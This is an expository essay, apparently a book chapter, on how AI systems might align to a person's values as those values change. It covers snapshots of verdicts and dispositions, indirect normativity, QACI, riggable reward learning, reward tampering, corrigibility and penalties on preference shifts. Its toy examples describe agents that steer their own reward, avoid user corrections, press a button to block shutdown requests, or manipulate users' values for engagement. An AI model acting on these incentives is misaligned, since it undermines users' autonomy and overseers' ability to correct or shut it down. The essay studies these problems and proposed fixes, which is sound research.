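Alice can't foresee in January every situation her assistant will meet. How well a snapshot works in the situations she didn't foresee depends on what it holds fixed. It might hold fixed her *verdicts*, the answers she gave to particular questions of value, or her *dispositions*, her way of reaching verdicts, including on questions she has not yet met.

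Developers have to store either kind of snapshot in a form a machine can use. *What are human values, and how do we align to them?* (2024) defines an alignment target as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function for training. This could be a list of Alice's approvals and refusals, or a reward model that developers fit to such a list to score any option. Both are snapshots of her verdicts, while a snapshot of her dispositions would be a working model of her mind that the assistant could query with new questions.

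### A treatment nobody had imagined

Suppose Alice tells her assistant which medical treatments she would want if she could not speak for herself. She accepts a pacemaker and a kidney transplant, and refuses permanent heavy sedation and a feeding tube. Some years later, an accident damages her brain and leaves her unconscious. Surgeons can now fit an implant that would restore her speech and movement. It would also replace her lost memories with new ones built from her messages and photographs. Nobody had imagined such an implant when she gave her answers.

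When a stored list of Alice's answers doesn't cover a question, the assistant needs another rule, such as refusing anything she did not approve or asking her family. Unless she chose that rule herself, the decision is no longer hers.

A reward model gives the implant a score whether or not her answers support one. Leave the feeding tube aside for a moment, and suppose the model looks at two features. Let s be 1 if a treatment leaves Alice unable to talk with her friends, and m be 1 if it alters her mind. A score of 1 means accept and −1 means refuse. Three different formulas fit her answers perfectly:

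| Treatment | s | m | Alice's answer | 1 − 2s | 1 − 2m | 1 − s − m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0 | 0 | accept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kidney transplant | 0 | 0 | accept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent sedation | 1 | 1 | refuse | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Memory implant | 0 | 1 | none | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Alice should have the implant if she refused sedation because it would cut her off from her friends, but not if she refused it because it would alter her mind. The third formula divides the weight evenly and gives the implant a score of 0, which reflects missing information rather than indifference. The developers would need her answer about a treatment that alters the mind but leaves her able to talk, and more answers about pacemakers would not help. They would also have to realise in January that the two features can occur separately.

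*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences in general fail to capture the rich meaning of the values behind them, and Alice's "no" to sedation is an example. Her choices may also depend on how she compared the options in front of her. She might have accepted the transplant mainly because the alternative was years of dialysis. *Preference learning of latent decision utilities with a human-like model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cites such context effects as one reason it is hard to infer what people want from what they choose.

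With a snapshot of her dispositions, the assistant can describe the implant to the model of January Alice and ask for an answer. The model can apply her reasons to the new case, or ask whether she would be able to tell the rebuilt memories from her own. There may still be no settled answer to find, because her idea of a memory has never had to cover anything like this. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, calls extending an idea to unfamiliar situations "concept extrapolation". The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog, and discusses whether there is only one way to extend a concept.

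In Alice's case, the model might accept the implant if the assistant describes it as restoring her memories, and refuse if the assistant describes it as giving her a machine's account of her life. Arbital considers a similar problem with a person who has circular preferences among pizza toppings. It suggests falling back on a simpler kind of help, such as letting them pick their own toppings, if what they would ask for varies wildly with how someone explains the circularity to them. That option isn't open to Alice while she is unconscious.

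### Answers that rest on a mistake

Alice refused the feeding tube because she believed that doctors could never remove one, but many patients need a tube only for a while. The stored list of her answers records her refusal but not the reason for it. A reward model can turn her mistake into a false account of what she cares about. To fit the refusal, it has to lower the score of some feature of feeding tubes, perhaps a long hospital stay, which also lowers the scores of other treatments with that feature.

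With a model of her dispositions, the assistant can easily correct the mistake by telling the model that doctors can remove feeding tubes and asking again. Arbital discusses a similar case, in which someone asks for orange juice without knowing that it is poisoned. But it also describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family and could be talked out of it in a long conversation about how revenge affects civilisations. That person may not have had any single fact wrong. The conversation might work by changing what they care about, and a model that can respond to the fact about feeding tubes can also respond to persuasion.

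If developers train the model only on Alice's quick answers, its account of how she thinks when she takes her time will be a guess. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes an AI that takes whichever action a person would approve of most after, for example, five days of thought, and identifies the lack of data on such judgments as a problem. A snapshot of Alice's dispositions can therefore rely on guesses, just as a reward model does. The snapshot's advantage is that the assistant can ask it for reasons, and people who know Alice can check whether they sound like hers.

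### Christiano's hypothetical deliberator

If we can use a model of a person to answer one new question, we could perhaps use it to answer the much larger question of what a powerful AI should do. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to define an AI's whole goal this way. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of telling it directly.

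The definition starts with a mathematical description of one person. Developers might get it from a detailed brain scan, or record what the person perceives and does and take the simplest model that fits the record. The definition then places this modelled person in a hypothetical environment with an immensely powerful computer, where they can do research, run simulations and think for as long as they want. Eventually they rate the results of the AI's behaviour with a number, and the AI's goal is to maximise this number. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version, in which the utility U(w) of a possible world w is how good the person would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the AI chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

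The AI only has to make good guesses about the outcome of this deliberation, since running it could take more computing power than exists. People can already guess that almost nobody would conclude, after a century of thought, that the AI should have poisoned their friends. For harder questions, the AI could gather evidence by talking to the real person. An AI with modest abilities might still struggle to reason about such an abstract definition.

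In Alice's case, the right decision about the implant is whatever a model of her would conclude after perhaps decades of studying memory. Drugging the real Alice wouldn't change which decision is right, because that depends on what the modelled Alice would conclude. But the modelled Alice has to look at what the AI does to judge it, so the AI could still gain by acting in ways that would win her over. She could put off looking until she felt wise enough to resist, but she would have to look eventually.

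Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. Researchers still want something similar. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs or states of the world as an ingredient for alignment, and accepts that the function may be slow and impractical.

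### Leake's question-and-answer interval

In Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a computer generates a file of about a gigabyte of random data and shows it to the user, who spends a day thinking and sends back an answer in a second file. The AI starts only after that. Its goal depends on what the user would have answered if the first file had contained a different question. Because QACI uses an exchange that really happened, developers don't need to build a model of a mind first.

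The random file serves as a marker. It is so long that it should appear nowhere else in the universe by chance, so an AI that knows its contents can identify the day in question. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, set out mathematically how to find the file and replace it. They consider pairs of programs, f and g. Program f takes a complete description of the world and separates it into the file, b, and everything else, τ. Program g takes a different file, b′, and combines it with τ to describe a world in which the user received b′ instead. Leaving out some terms, each pair gets a weight proportional to

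K(f, g) × S / (t_f + t_g).

K is larger for simpler programs, S measures how much of its past the altered world shares with the real one, and t_f and t_g are the programs' running times. These terms favour simple, fast programs that change little besides the file over programs that describe a very different world containing the same file.

The definition then uses the answer the user would go on to give in the altered world. The initial question is something like "return a good scoring of actions", and the answer has to be a mathematical function that scores each action available to the AI from 0 to 1. The AI can't be sure which laws of physics hold or exactly where the file is, so it combines the scores from many hypotheses, perhaps by averaging them. It then takes an action it expects to score well.

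A day is a short time to decide what a superintelligence should do, but the user can request another day in the answer. The answer can include mathematics that refers to what the user would have written if the file had contained the notes from the previous attempt. The next copy of the user reads those notes, adds to them and passes them on, until one copy is ready to give a final answer. The user can in effect think for thousands of years without any copy living through more than a day. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* includes writing that treats the proposal as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

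If Alice had taken part in January, her assistant could work out what she would have written had the file described the memory implant. Nothing it does afterwards can change who she was when she took part, so it can't improve its score that way. But whether it leaves the present Alice alone depends on the scores that January's copies wrote.

### When deliberation changes the deliberator

Both proposals start with a model of the person at a fixed time and then let the model keep thinking. A person who thinks hard for ten years changes, and a faithful model of that person has to change too. Suppose the model of Alice refuses the implant after an afternoon, accepts it after a year and refuses it again after ten. All three answers come from the same January snapshot, so the designer who chose the snapshot's date must also choose when in the simulation to take the answer.

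The designers also have to choose the simulated Alice's surroundings. In *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley*, a discussion of another design for deriving values from a brain, a participant points out that any simulation must put the brain in a particular circumstance, which "brings its own influences". Leaving Alice alone with a computer for ten years would not be neutral, since it might make her detached, and much of what the real Alice values comes from living among other people. If the designers give her simulated friends instead, they have to decide what the friends believe.

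The order in which a person hears the same arguments can change her answer. Say that Alice rates the implant from −10 to 10 and starts at 0. One argument, that the implant would help her recognise her friends, is worth 6 points in favour. Another, that she would trust memories a machine had partly made up, is worth 6 against. Like many people, she discounts arguments against the view she currently holds, in her case by half. If she hears the favourable argument first, her rating rises to 6, then falls to 3, and she accepts the implant. If she hears it second, her rating falls to −6, then rises to −3, and she refuses.

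The designers could treat this as a bias and make her count both arguments in full, which would leave her at 0 in either order. But order can also matter without any bias or obvious mistake on her part. If the modelled Alice first spends a year talking with people who live happily with rebuilt memories, she may stop caring whether her memories are accurate. The argument about invented memories would then no longer persuade her, because she no longer holds the value it appeals to. If she hears that argument first, she may decide never to spend the year that way.

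Letting her stop deliberating when she feels ready also has a problem, because the deliberation will have shaped her judgment of whether she is ready. Some people may want to stop immediately. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment, especially the status games they play, and that some of these games may make people want to freeze their views against further reflection.

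A more principled stopping point is where further reflection would change nothing. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano defines this with a function J that answers questions on a person's behalf. The person thinks about each question for a few days and can consult J meanwhile. If they always end up with the answers J gives, J has reached equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J can give its answers at random with fixed probabilities.

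The theorem allows many equilibria. In the extreme case of a person who simply believes whatever J tells them, every J is in equilibrium, including one that recommends murder. With more independent people, most of these would be ruled out, but several might remain, and the designers would again have to choose. A person at equilibrium would stop changing their mind, but they may have got there by a route their January self would not have trusted.

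### Many runs and short runs

One reply is to run the deliberation many times with the arguments in different orders and act only where the results agree, much as Yudkowsky tentatively suggested. Twenty arguments have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, too many for an AI to try, but a random sample would show whether the order makes much difference. If 98 of 100 runs end with Alice accepting the implant, the order probably doesn't matter much. If the runs split evenly, the assistant has learned that her January dispositions don't settle the question, which it could not learn from a reward model's score of 0.

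Agreement between runs is reassuring only about the things that vary between them. The runs may all agree because each one puts Alice alone in a quiet room, which makes her detached, or because each one starts from the manufacturer's description of the implant. The designers can vary the surroundings and the descriptions too, but they have to decide how widely. The wider the range, the less likely the runs are to agree, and if they disagree, the assistant still has to decide whether the surgeons should fit the implant.

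QACI relies more on short runs. Each copy of the user starts the day as the same person, so nobody becomes detached through years of isolation. This limits one kind of drift, but the notes passed between copies can introduce another. Suppose the first copy hears the favourable argument about the implant and writes down only that she has decided to accept it. The next copy begins with a reason to agree, as if she had heard the argument too. A careful user could write down both sides and her doubts, but a copy with one day to read the notes of thousands of others has to take much of it on trust.

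Long chains also accumulate accidents. In some of the imagined days, the user falls ill, is hit by a truck or spills coffee on the keyboard. If each day had a one-in-a-million chance of adding a serious error that later copies missed, a chain of a million days would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Leake has suggested giving slightly different questions to 1,000 copies at each step and filtering out garbled or missing answers. That should deal with such accidents, but it would help less against a bad argument that most of the copies find convincing.

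The safest way to use a snapshot of a person's dispositions is to run it briefly, without chaining runs together. An hour is long enough for a model of Alice to learn that feeding tubes can be removed, and probably too short to make her a different person. But she can correct only the mistakes she could recognize in that time.

### The faults that remain

A snapshot of dispositions does better than stored verdicts on some of the earlier cases. The assistant could use a model of Derek to predict what he would say about becoming a poet who hates poetry. If he would accept a few miserable years but want to be able to quit, the assistant has a reason to let him. If he would want to be a poet no matter what, the assistant would still push him.

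For Charlie, the therapy chatbot's user, what would be frozen depends on how he responds to questions. Once someone pointed out his unhealthy patterns of thought, a model of him might start to produce doubts about them, as the real Charlie might have.

Bob is harder to help. If the developers record him while he is a conspiracy theorist, they also record his habit of treating doubt as a trick, and a short run of hypothetical deliberation will probably end with him asking for more conspiracy content. A long run might free him from his conspiracy beliefs, but only by changing him a great deal, using arguments that someone else selected. Hypothetical deliberation therefore offers the most to people with the worst starting points, but the designers also influence the results most for those people. The real Bob also can't object to how the designers run the deliberation.

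Neither kind of snapshot gives the real person's later changes any authority of their own. If Alice recovers and comes to care most about long dinners with friends, the assistant could consult the model of January Alice about whether to respect the change. But the model's answer would be based only on descriptions of those dinners, without Alice's experience of them.

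## Can an AI follow changes in a person's values without causing them?

Suppose Alice comes to love long dinners through her friends and her own experience. Designers might want her assistant to accept this change, but to gain nothing from causing such a change itself. Researchers have tried to achieve this by altering how an AI learns its goal, how it plans ahead and which of its effects count toward its goal.

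### Learning a goal while acting on it

An assistant that follows Alice for years has to learn what she wants while acting on it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied such agents in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their main example is a child who can ask either parent which career to pursue, and the first answer is final. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts a reward function that gives a reward of 10. If the parent says "doctor", the child adopts one that gives only 1, because success as a doctor is harder.

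Suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother, because her answer leads to more reward. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process *riggable*, meaning the agent can steer what it expects to learn. The child would even give up some reward to steer it. If asking the mother took away one point under both reward functions, the child would still ask her and get 9 points instead of 1.

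Now suppose the child believes that the parents agree and are equally likely to favour either career. Asking either parent reveals a preference that was already settled. This process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

In the remaining case, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is therefore *unriggable*, because the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might learn is the same whatever the agent does. But the child can still influence the result. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides the career, and there was no fact about the right career to discover before the child asked.

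An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. Its goal is normally for its own side to win, but before the toss it can choose to make its goal a win for the other side instead. Either way, the chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An AI could similarly reverse what each of its users comes to want without changing the proportion of users who want each thing.

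Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process gives the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, if the range of possible worlds is wide enough. This means someone could redescribe even the chess player as merely learning facts, if those facts pointed to strange enough reward functions. Designers therefore can't rely on uninfluenceability alone and also need to check that the agent is learning about the right thing.

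### What the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their proposed fix with an envelope containing the reward function an agent must maximise. If someone filled the envelope an hour ago, the agent cannot alter its goal. If someone will fill it in an hour, the agent can put in its own reward function first. The designer can instead specify the reward function that someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent then learns nothing about its goal by tampering with the envelope.

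The researchers tested this in a small grid, where the agent could walk to the father, the mother, some money or a stethoscope. Each move cost 0.1. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it reached. The counterfactual agent adopted the answer it would have received by walking straight to the mother. The scores below treat the mother's answer as correct:

| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
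|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knew what the mother would say, but only an answer it had received could change its goal, so it walked to her and back before collecting the money. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking. Without an answer, it split its goal equally between the two careers, so it went for the money. An assistant that expects an unwelcome answer from Alice could likewise do better by not asking her.

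When the parents might disagree, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer. It scored badly partly because the researchers had chosen the mother as the authority. The experiment shows that the repair removes the incentive to steer or avoid an answer, but it doesn't show how to choose whose answer counts.

For Alice, the repair would mean serving the values she would have had in June if nobody had switched the assistant on. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made in the imagined history. Suppose the assistant reminds Alice to book a test, and the result shows that diet has nothing to do with her illness. In the imagined history she never took the test, so the assistant may keep refusing her fast food.

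Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, but Alice wants an assistant she can correct as she goes.

### Planning around a change of goal

Another approach lets people replace the AI's goal and tries to make the AI indifferent to the replacement. In the main example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the agent's first reward function rewards rocks instead. The user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change its rewards by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent makes the rewards for both rocks and diamonds positive and collects everything.

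Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent scores the whole future with the reward function it has now. Changing the function later earns it nothing directly. What it does about the user depends on how it predicts its own future actions:

- An agent that plans around the correction foresees that it would stop gathering rocks. It wants rocks now, so it avoids the user and gathers them.
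- An agent that ignores the correction plans as if it will pursue its present goal forever. It has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

Alice's assistant might have the goal of refusing to order her fast food, and she might be able to replace that goal at any time. If the assistant takes this into account when it plans, it has a reason to keep her away from friends who might change her mind. If it ignores the possibility, it refuses in January, has no reason to prevent her from asking in June, and places the order when she does. But it also has no special reason to protect her values from an advertiser. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let the user change it.

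Their result assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. That may be reasonable for a number stored in a computer, but Alice's values affect what she does, so her assistant could still gain by changing them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a way to make an agent with almost any goal accept updates. In one example, an agent must cross a square that may trigger a shutdown request to reach its target, but it can detour to press a button that blocks such requests. If designers forbid the agent to refuse requests, it presses the button, and if they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger a request.

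Hudson first lets the agent refuse without penalty, so that it has nothing to gain from the detour. If the agent accepts, it receives the reward it would have expected from refusing, plus a small bonus. Suppose taking the direct route and refusing is worth 10, and the detour is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, taking the direct route and accepting is worth 10.1, more than any alternative. The agent must care only about the reward for its present choice, or it would again have a reason to protect its future goals.

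This makes the assistant easier for Alice to correct, but doesn't stop it from shaping what she asks for. If its underlying goal is her future satisfaction, it can still score well by making her easy to satisfy. Hudson notes that Carroll and colleagues ask which date's preferences to use, while the transformation concerns whether an agent allows updates at all.

### Serving the person who would have developed anyway

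Carroll and colleagues consider two rules based on how the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. *Natural-shifts reward* scores each step by the values the person would probably have had by then. If P₀(θₜ = θ) is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t without the AI's influence, the AI maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ).

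Unlike a snapshot, this allows the person's values to develop. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and the system has three steps. Left alone, he would have his altered values for the first step and his natural values for the other two. The system scores highest, with 120 points, by showing him the content once (100 points) and then leaving him alone for two steps (10 points each). He recovers one step later than he would have if left alone from the start.

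The rule still permits manipulation for other reasons. The man who drinks too little water would keep his original aim if left alone, so the AI still scores well by making him anxious enough to drink more. Derek would also keep wanting to be a poet, so his assistant still pushes him into a life he will hate.

*Constrained real-time reward* scores each step by the person's actual values at that step, but the AI may use only policies that don't change how likely the person's values are to develop in any particular way. The AI therefore can't delay Bob's recovery by even one step. The constraint also protects Derek and the anxious drinker. But in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues study, it allows the AI only to do nothing.

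Taken literally, the constraint is extremely strict. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so an assistant couldn't tell Alice about a test result she would not otherwise have heard. But the constraint compares only the probabilities of different values, not which values go with which circumstances. The chess player that swaps its goals leaves those probabilities unchanged, so an AI that swapped a person's goals in the same way could satisfy the constraint.

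### A simulated recommender system

Some of the same researchers had already tested a penalty for steering people away from their natural development. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they expected to see. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, so a system could increase engagement by moving people toward those preferences. They approximated natural development by showing users a random selection of items.

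They compared systems that maximised engagement alone with systems that also had to choose items suited to users' initial preferences and to the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. All three scores had equal weight:

| System | Engagement by actual preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
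| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system drove users towards one narrow set of preferences. Adding the penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and kept users closer to their initial and natural preferences. Engagement fell by about 30%. The researchers call this drop slight, but it might matter to a business that relies on advertising.

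Because a real company can't see its users' preferences directly, the researchers also trained a model to infer preferences, and how they change, from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. A penalised system trained on that model's predictions still scored 15.52 when they tested it against the simulated users' true preferences, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. This suggests the method can work with imperfect information.

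This result is not evidence that the resulting preferences are better. The combined score rose partly because the researchers trained the penalised systems to raise it, and they chose a setting that would reward manipulation. They also had to assume they knew roughly how preferences determine choices, and they expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways.

### Giving no credit for effects through the person

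*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to avoid rewarding an AI for using a person as a means to an end. The designer first marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A user's political beliefs might be an example. The designer then predicts how that part would develop under some default behaviour. The AI scores each possible action as if the delicate part had developed as predicted, whatever the action's real effect on it.

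Their simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. Under a path-specific objective, the agent scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

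This goes further than natural-shifts reward in one respect. If the designer marks the drinker's aim as delicate, the AI scores its plans as if he still aimed for two units and drank one. Making him anxious doesn't raise a plan's score, because the extra drinking comes only through his changed aim.

The agent can still change people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who became more interested in any topic the system showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Accurate recommendations kept showing users the topics they already liked, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

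The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The researchers give the example of a user who happens to be radicalised by the content that interests them most. A system could cause great harm to that user merely by being accurate. The researchers suggest political preferences may be fairly stable because these already withstand pressure from many directions, but say stability is hard to prove.

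An AI may also take advantage of changes it caused by accident. In the ice-cream example, an agent that sometimes acts at random may knock the person into the river and then deliberately use the clear path. Similarly, an assistant that unintentionally makes Alice dependent on it could treat her dependence as a new fact about the world.

There is also a practical obstacle. When a decision has effects over more than one step, the designer generally can't tell from experiments alone how much of an outcome came through the delicate part. The designer also needs assumptions or a simulation, which for Alice means a good model of how her mind would have developed.

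### What counts as doing nothing?

The baseline for these rules is clear in Bob's example because "do nothing" is one of the system's two actions. An assistant like Alice's has no obvious equivalent. If she asks whether a symptom is serious, silence may influence her as much as an answer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is hard to define in practice and recommend more caution where defining it is especially hard.

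Ideally, the recommender simulation would have used a baseline of how users would develop if they could see and process everything available. Nobody can observe such users, so it used random selections instead. But a random selection depends on what people happen to have uploaded, and a feed full of poor or extreme material still influences the people who see it.

Designers also have to decide when the imagined history begins. If it begins in January and runs for five years, the imagined Alice may have a different job and friends, and the real Alice may not recognise the wishes her assistant serves. Starting again from her actual state each week avoids this, but makes the assistant's past influence part of the baseline. Suppose the assistant accidentally shifts her values by 0.1 on a ten-point scale each week, always in the same direction. Each weekly comparison shows a shift of only 0.1,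 but after a year the total is 5.2.

Switching off one assistant wouldn't remove AI from Alice's life either, because her friends' assistants may influence her friends, who may then influence her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* extends the problem to a population and examines how the effects of alignment depend on people's social connections and on how much people differ from one another. For a baseline without any AI, designers would have to imagine a different society.

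Even a well-defined baseline may be a poor guide. Someone left alone may become more addicted to gambling, and an AI optimizing natural-shifts reward would then serve the growing addiction. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path reflects addiction, discrimination or violence.

### When the purpose is to change someone

These rules work worst for people who want an AI to change them. For example, without her personal trainer's influence, Diana stays tired, and while tired she would rather not exercise. Under natural-shifts reward, the trainer would therefore not urge her to exercise. Constrained real-time reward leads to the same result, because urging her to exercise would change her.

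Under natural-shifts reward, a therapy chatbot is more useful to patients who are already likely to recover. Suppose a patient, Charlie, would eventually have questioned his unhealthy patterns of thought without help. The chatbot would then come to serve the Charlie who questions them. But if he would never have questioned them alone, the reward gives the chatbot no incentive to help him start, although he may need therapy more. Carroll and colleagues say that both rules forgo the chance for an AI to help people improve on their natural development.

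*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting influence instead of eliminating it. The designer chooses a baseline policy suited to the setting, which for an AI tutor might be the behaviour of a human tutor. At each step, the designer measures the distance between the pupil's expected preferences under the AI and under the baseline. One limit applies to the distance at any step and another to the total. The proposal models beliefs separately, so teaching a fact doesn't count as influence unless it also changes what the pupil wants.

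A tutor could then do a lot of teaching, but the sum penalizes a lasting change again every week. Suppose one lesson gives a pupil a permanent love of Bach, which puts their preferences 0.1 away from the baseline. The AI then uses 0.1 of its allowance every week, even if it never mentions Bach again, so an allowance of 5 lasts 50 weeks. The measure also compares averages, so the chess player's swap would count as no influence.

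*Constructive Alignment* leaves open the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance, and says that choosing each involves a value judgment. For example, a strict tutor and an easy-going one may teach the same pupil to care about different things. If the designer picks one tutor as the baseline, the AI can change the pupil as that tutor would without penalty, but changing the pupil as the other tutor would counts as influence.

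## Must the earlier self or the later self approve a change?

A designer who can't decide between the strict tutor and the easy-going one might let the pupil decide. Under an *endorsement test*, a change of values is acceptable if a specified version of the person approves of it. But a pupil who now loves Bach may be grateful for lessons they would have refused a year earlier, so the designer still has to choose which version to ask.

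### Asking afterwards

The best-known endorsement test comes from public policy. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for a way of presenting a choice that steers people without taking away any options, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. They hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean that a nudge is legitimate if the person would agree to it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, as much time as they need and no errors in reasoning. The official who designs the nudge has to work out what the person would say without asking them, and an AI using the test would have to do the same.

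The test works well when people already wanted the outcome. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) includes two examples. Luke keeps forgetting his heart medication and is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. Ted has long wanted to stop smoking and is glad that graphic warnings on the packet finally put him off. Both men would also have approved of these measures beforehand.

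In a harder case, Mary likes whichever health plan is the default, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive, and has no interest in switching. Sunstein accepts that her approval can't decide between the plans, and that officials may have to ask directly which would be better for her. He also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. He replies that the test still rules out nudges whose results people dislike.

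Someone must also decide what the idealised conditions are. Pettigrew imagines a nudge that gets someone to raise their pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. Suppose they prefer to pay £140 because they care little about their life after retirement. Their idealised self will be glad of the nudge if this counts as an error in reasoning, but may not be if it is simply what they care about. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether it is an error. Pettigrew would nearly always go by the person's own idea of what is rational. An AI that did the same would not treat every preference it finds odd as a mistake to correct.

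Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test can't settle decisions that transform a person, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with someone who has no children and prefers it that way. They value a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. They know from talking to parents that they would probably form a very strong bond with a child they adopted. If so, they would then value being a parent at 128 and being child-free at 4. Suppose the government nudges them into adopting. They are glad afterwards, so the nudge passes the test, but officials have steered them towards something they did not want, knowing that this would make them want it. They would also have been content if the government had left them alone.

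Better information doesn't help in the new parent's case, because the new parent isn't wrong about anything. If Bob became a conspiracy theorist because he believed false claims, however, his idealised self might see through them and regret the change.

People often reason about their own choices in the same way. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) gives the example of deciding to spend the evening working on a paper instead of going to the cinema, because she will be glad of it tomorrow. That seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old who reasons that she would love her child and be glad she had it has a poor reason to have a baby now.

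Pettigrew adapts Harman's argument into a case about delaying a pregnancy. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. But if she conceives now, she will come to love the child she has and prefer having that child to any other, including the healthy one she would have had later.

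Harman thinks such a mother's gladness is reasonable, because it is reasonable to be glad that someone you love exists, even if you can see that things would have gone better otherwise. But the mother is glad because she loves a particular child, and before she conceives there is no such child to love. Harman's gladness about the paper is different, because it is a sign that working was the better choice all along. Harman also sets aside cases where the gladness is unreasonable or based on misleading evidence, so her criticism applies even to the idealised version of the test.

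Harman is mainly concerned with people who choose for themselves. An AI acts for someone else, so its position is closer to that of the parents in *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015), who decide for their children. Howard retells a story about an old French clown who blessed his father on television for breaking his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. She also discusses a case from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist considers a treatment that will make a patient give up a philosophical belief and then approve of the treatment. The psychiatrist may be able to say only that the treatment will make the patient glad of it, which explains her approval but doesn't justify the treatment.

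Howard nevertheless thinks Rawls was too quick to dismiss later approval. Every value has some cause, and a child whose parents insist on piano lessons may grow up with good reasons of their own for being grateful. She proposes considering the person's attitudes in all the relevant futures, including those where the parent holds back. The clown's gratitude then counts for much less, because if his father had left his legs alone, he would presumably have been just as glad of that. But when people would be content in every future, as with Mary's health plans, the comparison may produce a tie.

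### Asking beforehand

A familiar thought experiment in AI alignment supports asking the earlier self for approval. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill some if he took it. Telling him he would be delighted with the change afterwards would only give him another reason to refuse.

The argument is strong because the earlier Gandhi's judgment doesn't depend on the pill. An AI that needs approval beforehand can't get it by first turning the person into someone who approves. Requiring prior approval also rules out the nudge towards adoption and implies that Deborah should wait.

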